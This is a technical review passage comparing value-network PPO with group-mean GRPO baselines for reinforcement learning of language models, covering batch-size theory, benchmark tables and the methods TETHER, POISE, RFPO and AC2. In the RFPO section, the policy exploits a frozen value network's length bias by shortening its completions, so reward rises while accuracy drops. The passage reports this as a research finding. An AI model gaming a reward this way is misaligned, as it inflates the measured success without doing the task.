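- The alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient estimate and the true gradient. It is 1 if the estimate points the right way on average.
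- The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the estimate from one completion, divided by the squared length of the average estimate.

For a batch of $B$ completions, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

A larger batch reduces the effect of noise but can't raise the cosine above $c$. Bootstrapping from an imperfect value network usually lowers both $\nu$ and $c$, so it helps small batches and limits large ones. If PPO leads at small batches and GRPO has the better alignment, the two methods are equally good at

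$$B^*=\frac{q\,\nu_{\text{GRPO}}-\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{1-q},\qquad q=\Big(\frac{c_{\text{PPO}}}{c_{\text{GRPO}}}\Big)^2.$$

Suppose GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 2,000, and a heavily bootstrapped PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 500. With 100 completions, the expected cosine is 0.22 for GRPO and 0.33 for PPO. With 10,000, it is 0.91 for GRPO and 0.78 for PPO. The two are equal at about 2,170 completions. If PPO bootstraps less and has an alignment of 0.95 and a noise scale of 1,000, they are equal at about 8,260. At λ = 1 PPO has no bootstrapping bias, so if it also has less noise, GRPO's expected cosine approaches PPO's as the number of completions grows but never exceeds it.

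A value network is more worth training for longer tasks because each sampled token adds a random term to the gradient estimate, while the outcome reward is still a single number. The upper bound on the estimate's variance therefore grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

The team checked this explanation on two simulated control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million trajectories. The formula predicted the measured cosines with a median error of 0.003 on HalfCheetah, a running robot, and 0.015 on Pendulum, a pole-balancing task. When episodes became 40 times longer, GRPO's noise scale rose 28-fold on HalfCheetah and 41-fold on Pendulum. The team did not make these measurements for the language-model runs in the main comparison, where Adam and slightly outdated completions weaken the link between the gradient's direction and progress.

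#### Results with language models

The mathematics runs trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with completions of up to 4,096 tokens. The terminal runs trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens of context. PPO sampled one completion per prompt, while GRPO sampled groups of 16, or smaller groups in the smallest mathematics batches. The table gives average test scores as percentages. α is the setting in the length-adapted λ, and a larger α means less bootstrapping.

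| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
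| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, GRPO led heavily bootstrapped PPO from a batch of 1,024 onwards, but it only tied with the two lightly bootstrapped versions at the largest batch. PPO led most clearly at batches of 4 and 16, which few developers would use. At 256, its best version led by 0.8 points. Scores barely changed between 1,024 and 4,096, so the tie may partly reflect a limit on how much this model could learn within the run.

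The value network made a larger difference on terminal tasks, where PPO led by 2.9 to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes. These results come from a single training seed. The reported standard errors cover only repeated evaluations of the finished policies, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

The control tasks show the same effect of length more cleanly. On Pendulum, GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at a batch size of 4 with 5-step episodes, 256 with 25-step episodes, and 65,536 with 200-step episodes. On HalfCheetah with 200-step episodes, lightly bootstrapped PPO still led at the largest batch size tested.

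Removing bootstrapping altogether made almost no difference in the control tasks, but a little bootstrapping may help in language models. On Reasoning Gym puzzles, Venkatraman and colleagues got clearly higher training reward with λ = 0.999888 than with λ = 1, averaged over two seeds. For their longest completions, that λ corresponds to an α of about 1.1.

#### Results at equal cost

On terminal tasks, PPO with a batch of 128 and α = 0.5 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The 91 GPU-hours exclude about 50 for value pretraining, which several runs shared. Including all of the pretraining brings PPO's total to about 141 GPU-hours, less than half of GRPO's. At a batch of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation.

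Wei and colleagues conclude that value networks are worth training only at small budgets, but their terminal scores may support wider use. PPO with α = 1.5 and a batch of 512 completions scored 38.8, about the same as GRPO with a batch of 2,048. Both runs made 200 updates, so the value network may have replaced three quarters of the completions even near the best score. However, on held-out tasks from the training collection, the same PPO run scored 62.3 and the GRPO run 70.8. Each setting had only one seed, so it remains unresolved whether a value network can make up for the smaller batch.

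### One completion per prompt or sixteen

Qi and colleagues tested their full recipe, BPCO, which samples one completion per prompt, against Dr. GRPO, which sampled 16. BPCO combines the changes from their small test, such as bounded predictions, Monte Carlo targets and unnormalised advantages. Dr. GRPO trained on fewer prompts so that both methods used the same total number of completions. All methods used DPPO for the policy update, so they differed mainly in how they estimated advantages.

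Trained on about 40,300 math problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned faster and scored higher on the 2025 AIME with BPCO than with the group mean. BPCO also did better on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, but the two methods did about equally well on the version of that model without post-training. When a language model graded open-ended answers, BPCO learned faster, but the group mean eventually caught up.

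How well the value network was trained mattered as much as whether one was used. A PPO baseline with Monte Carlo targets and a length-adapted λ, but with unbounded predictions and normalised advantages, stopped improving on Qwen3-30B-A3B after 100 steps. In the SP³O experiments on a 4-billion-parameter model, ordinary PPO did worse than GRPO, but PPO with the modified value loss did better than GRPO. A disappointing first attempt at PPO is therefore weak evidence against value networks in general.

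BPCO's comparison counts completions but not the computation and memory for the second network, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs. The comparison supports BPCO as an alternative of similar or better quality, but doesn't show that it needs less computation or memory.

Hou and colleagues also matched the number of completions per batch, using 128 prompts with one completion each for SAO and 16 prompts with eight completions each for GRPO. With the same token masking, SAO solved 29.8% of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and GRPO solved 27.0%. That lead is small enough to be chance, but SAO also led on four mathematical tests. The methods were close at first and separated after about 400 steps, so a short trial could have missed the difference. SAO was later used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

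### Mixing the group mean with the prediction

EVPO switches between an average reward and the value network's predictions. TETHER, by Venkatraman and colleagues, blends them:

$$b_{i,t}=(1-\rho)\,b_i^{\text{LOO}}+\rho\,V_\phi(h_{i,t}).$$

Here $b_i^{\text{LOO}}$ is the average reward of the other completions in the group, and ρ is the weight on the value network's prediction. If the group average is 0.4, the prediction is 0.8 and ρ is 0.5, the baseline is 0.6.

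After each batch, the program finds the ρ that would have predicted the observed returns best. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives

$$\hat\rho=\frac{\sum_{i,t}(R_i-b_i^{\text{LOO}})\,(V_\phi(h_{i,t})-b_i^{\text{LOO}})}{\sum_{i,t}(V_\phi(h_{i,t})-b_i^{\text{LOO}})^2}.$$

The weight rises if the network's prediction differs from the group average in the direction of the actual outcome. The program then moves ρ 5% of the way towards this estimate and uses the new value on the next batch. Using it on the same batch would let a completion's own reward influence its baseline, which would bias the policy gradient. Because ρ starts at zero, an untrained value network has little effect at first.

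TETHER earned more training reward than the plain value network on all four tasks. It beat the group mean on Reasoning Gym and on formal proofs in Lean, matched it on predicting program inputs and outputs, and remained behind it on Sudoku. Oddly, ρ settled at its highest value on Sudoku, where the plain value network had performed worst. The researchers suspect that the network was poor early on and that the resulting damage to the policy persisted. The experiments used models with 4 billion parameters and two or three seeds per method.

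TETHER suits a developer who already samples groups and wants to add a value network at low risk. It doesn't save anything, since it needs both the groups and the value network.

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) reduces both kinds of overhead. Its method, POISE, samples two completions per prompt and trains a small predictor on the policy's internal states, which the policy computes anyway. The predictor computes each completion's baseline from the other completion's states, so the baseline can't depend on the tokens it is used to evaluate. The predictor adds negligible computation, but it estimates the value of the prompt and doesn't assign credit to individual tokens.

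### Using the network as the reward

A value network is more worth training if its predictions can replace some of the rewards. For reward-free policy optimization (RFPO), *Unlocking the Critic* freezes a trained value network and uses its prediction at the last token as the only reward. The same network supplies the baseline. This stage uses no checker, but the network was already trained on 563,200 checked completions.

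Using the raw prediction as the reward failed because the network predicted lower values for longer completions, and the policy exploited this by writing shorter ones. Within 100 steps, completions became 73% shorter and validation accuracy fell by 17 points, while the average reward rose far above the true success rate.

The fix has two parts, which the researchers fitted on 512 checked completions:

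1. They sorted the completions by length into ten bins and measured how the prediction changed with length, separately for correct and incorrect answers. The average of the two patterns gives an offset $b(\ell)$ for a completion of length $\ell$, which the program subtracts from the prediction.
2. They replaced the corrected score with a reward of 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold made the share of positive rewards equal to the share of correct answers.

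The binary reward agreed with the checker on 93.4% of these completions. Once a completion passes the threshold, a higher score doesn't increase its reward. The threshold and the length correction were both necessary. With the threshold but no length correction, completions became 20% shorter within 100 steps. With the length correction but no threshold, accuracy on the 2026 AIME peaked at 29.2%, above the 25.0% that ordinary PPO reached, and then fell to 16.2%.

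After 300 steps, RFPO averaged 41.1% on four tests and ordinary PPO averaged 41.8%. The starting policy scored 40.0%, so neither method had much effect, and their similar scores are weak evidence that they are interchangeable. The frozen reward also came to overestimate success, and by step 300 the share of positive rewards exceeded the true success rate by about five points.

RFPO reduced the median step time from 582 to 421 seconds, saving about 107 GPU-hours over 300 steps. Preparing the value network took 939 GPU-hours. If that preparation served no other purpose, about nine such runs would be needed to save as many GPU-hours as it used, but here it also produced the starting policy.

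Scoring unfinished completions could save more. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half of RFPO's completions were unfinished, yet it averaged 47.6% validation accuracy, compared with 46.6% for PPO under the same limit. At 1,024 tokens, almost no completions finished, and validation accuracy fell from 49.1% to 39.1%. The network's predictions were no longer reliable on text so unlike its training data.

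### Updating before the completion ends

Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, avoid generating the rest of many completions altogether. Their method, AC2, works in chunks of 10,000 tokens:

1. The program takes a stored completion, cuts it at a random point and samples 16 continuations of one chunk each.
2. The value model predicts the chance of success at the end of each chunk.
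3. A chunk's advantage is its prediction minus the average of the 16, and the policy update uses only the new tokens.

This relies entirely on predictions, as λ = 0 does, so AC2 first checks whether they are accurate enough. It uses them on a problem only if the recent average error over all problems is low, the last error on that problem was even lower, and the policy has solved the problem at least once. Otherwise, it runs the continuations to the end and uses the real rewards. It also runs full continuations for a quarter of the problems that pass the check, to keep measuring the error.

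The policy and value model share one set of weights, which avoids storing a second network. The model is prompted for a value between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1, and the prompt includes a successful earlier solution when one exists.

The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 5,200 olympiad proof problems and tested it on 60 others. AC2 passed GRPO's best score of 18.50% with 2.5 times less generation compute, and later reached 20.57%. The comparison excludes the compute used to update the model, though generation compute closely tracked total GPU-hours in the main run.

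Two ablations help explain why predictions could replace rewards here. When the program stopped testing accuracy on individual problems, the score at step 40 was 13.1%, compared with 15.3% for an otherwise similar run that kept the test. With chunks of 2,000 tokens, the score peaked at 16.6% and then declined. Values probably change more over 10,000 tokens than over 2,000, which makes the differences easier to detect despite prediction errors.

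The accuracy test requires revisiting the same problems many times, so AC2 doesn't yet suit training that uses each problem only once.

### Which method to choose

Some settings leave little choice between a value network and a group mean. If each prompt allows only one attempt, as when an agent learns from live users, there is no group to average. If the GPUs have no room for a second network, a group mean is the practical option. VinePPO's sampled continuations also avoid the value network, but generation then takes much more compute.

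The group mean is the better default when completions are short, generating them takes little compute, and batches contain about 1,000 or more. It is simpler, and a value network has little noise left to remove. A value network is most worth training when completions are long and take a lot of compute, batches contain a few hundred completions or fewer, and training runs asynchronously. The case for training one is stronger still if useful privileged information is available or if several runs can share one pretrained network.

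Between these extremes, a developer who already has a working group-mean system can add TETHER and watch the fitted weight. If the weight stays near zero, the network's predictions add little to the group average. If it rises, the developer can next try one completion per prompt with Monte Carlo targets and light bootstrapping. This trial should give both methods the same number of GPU-hours, including value pretraining, and run each with several seeds.
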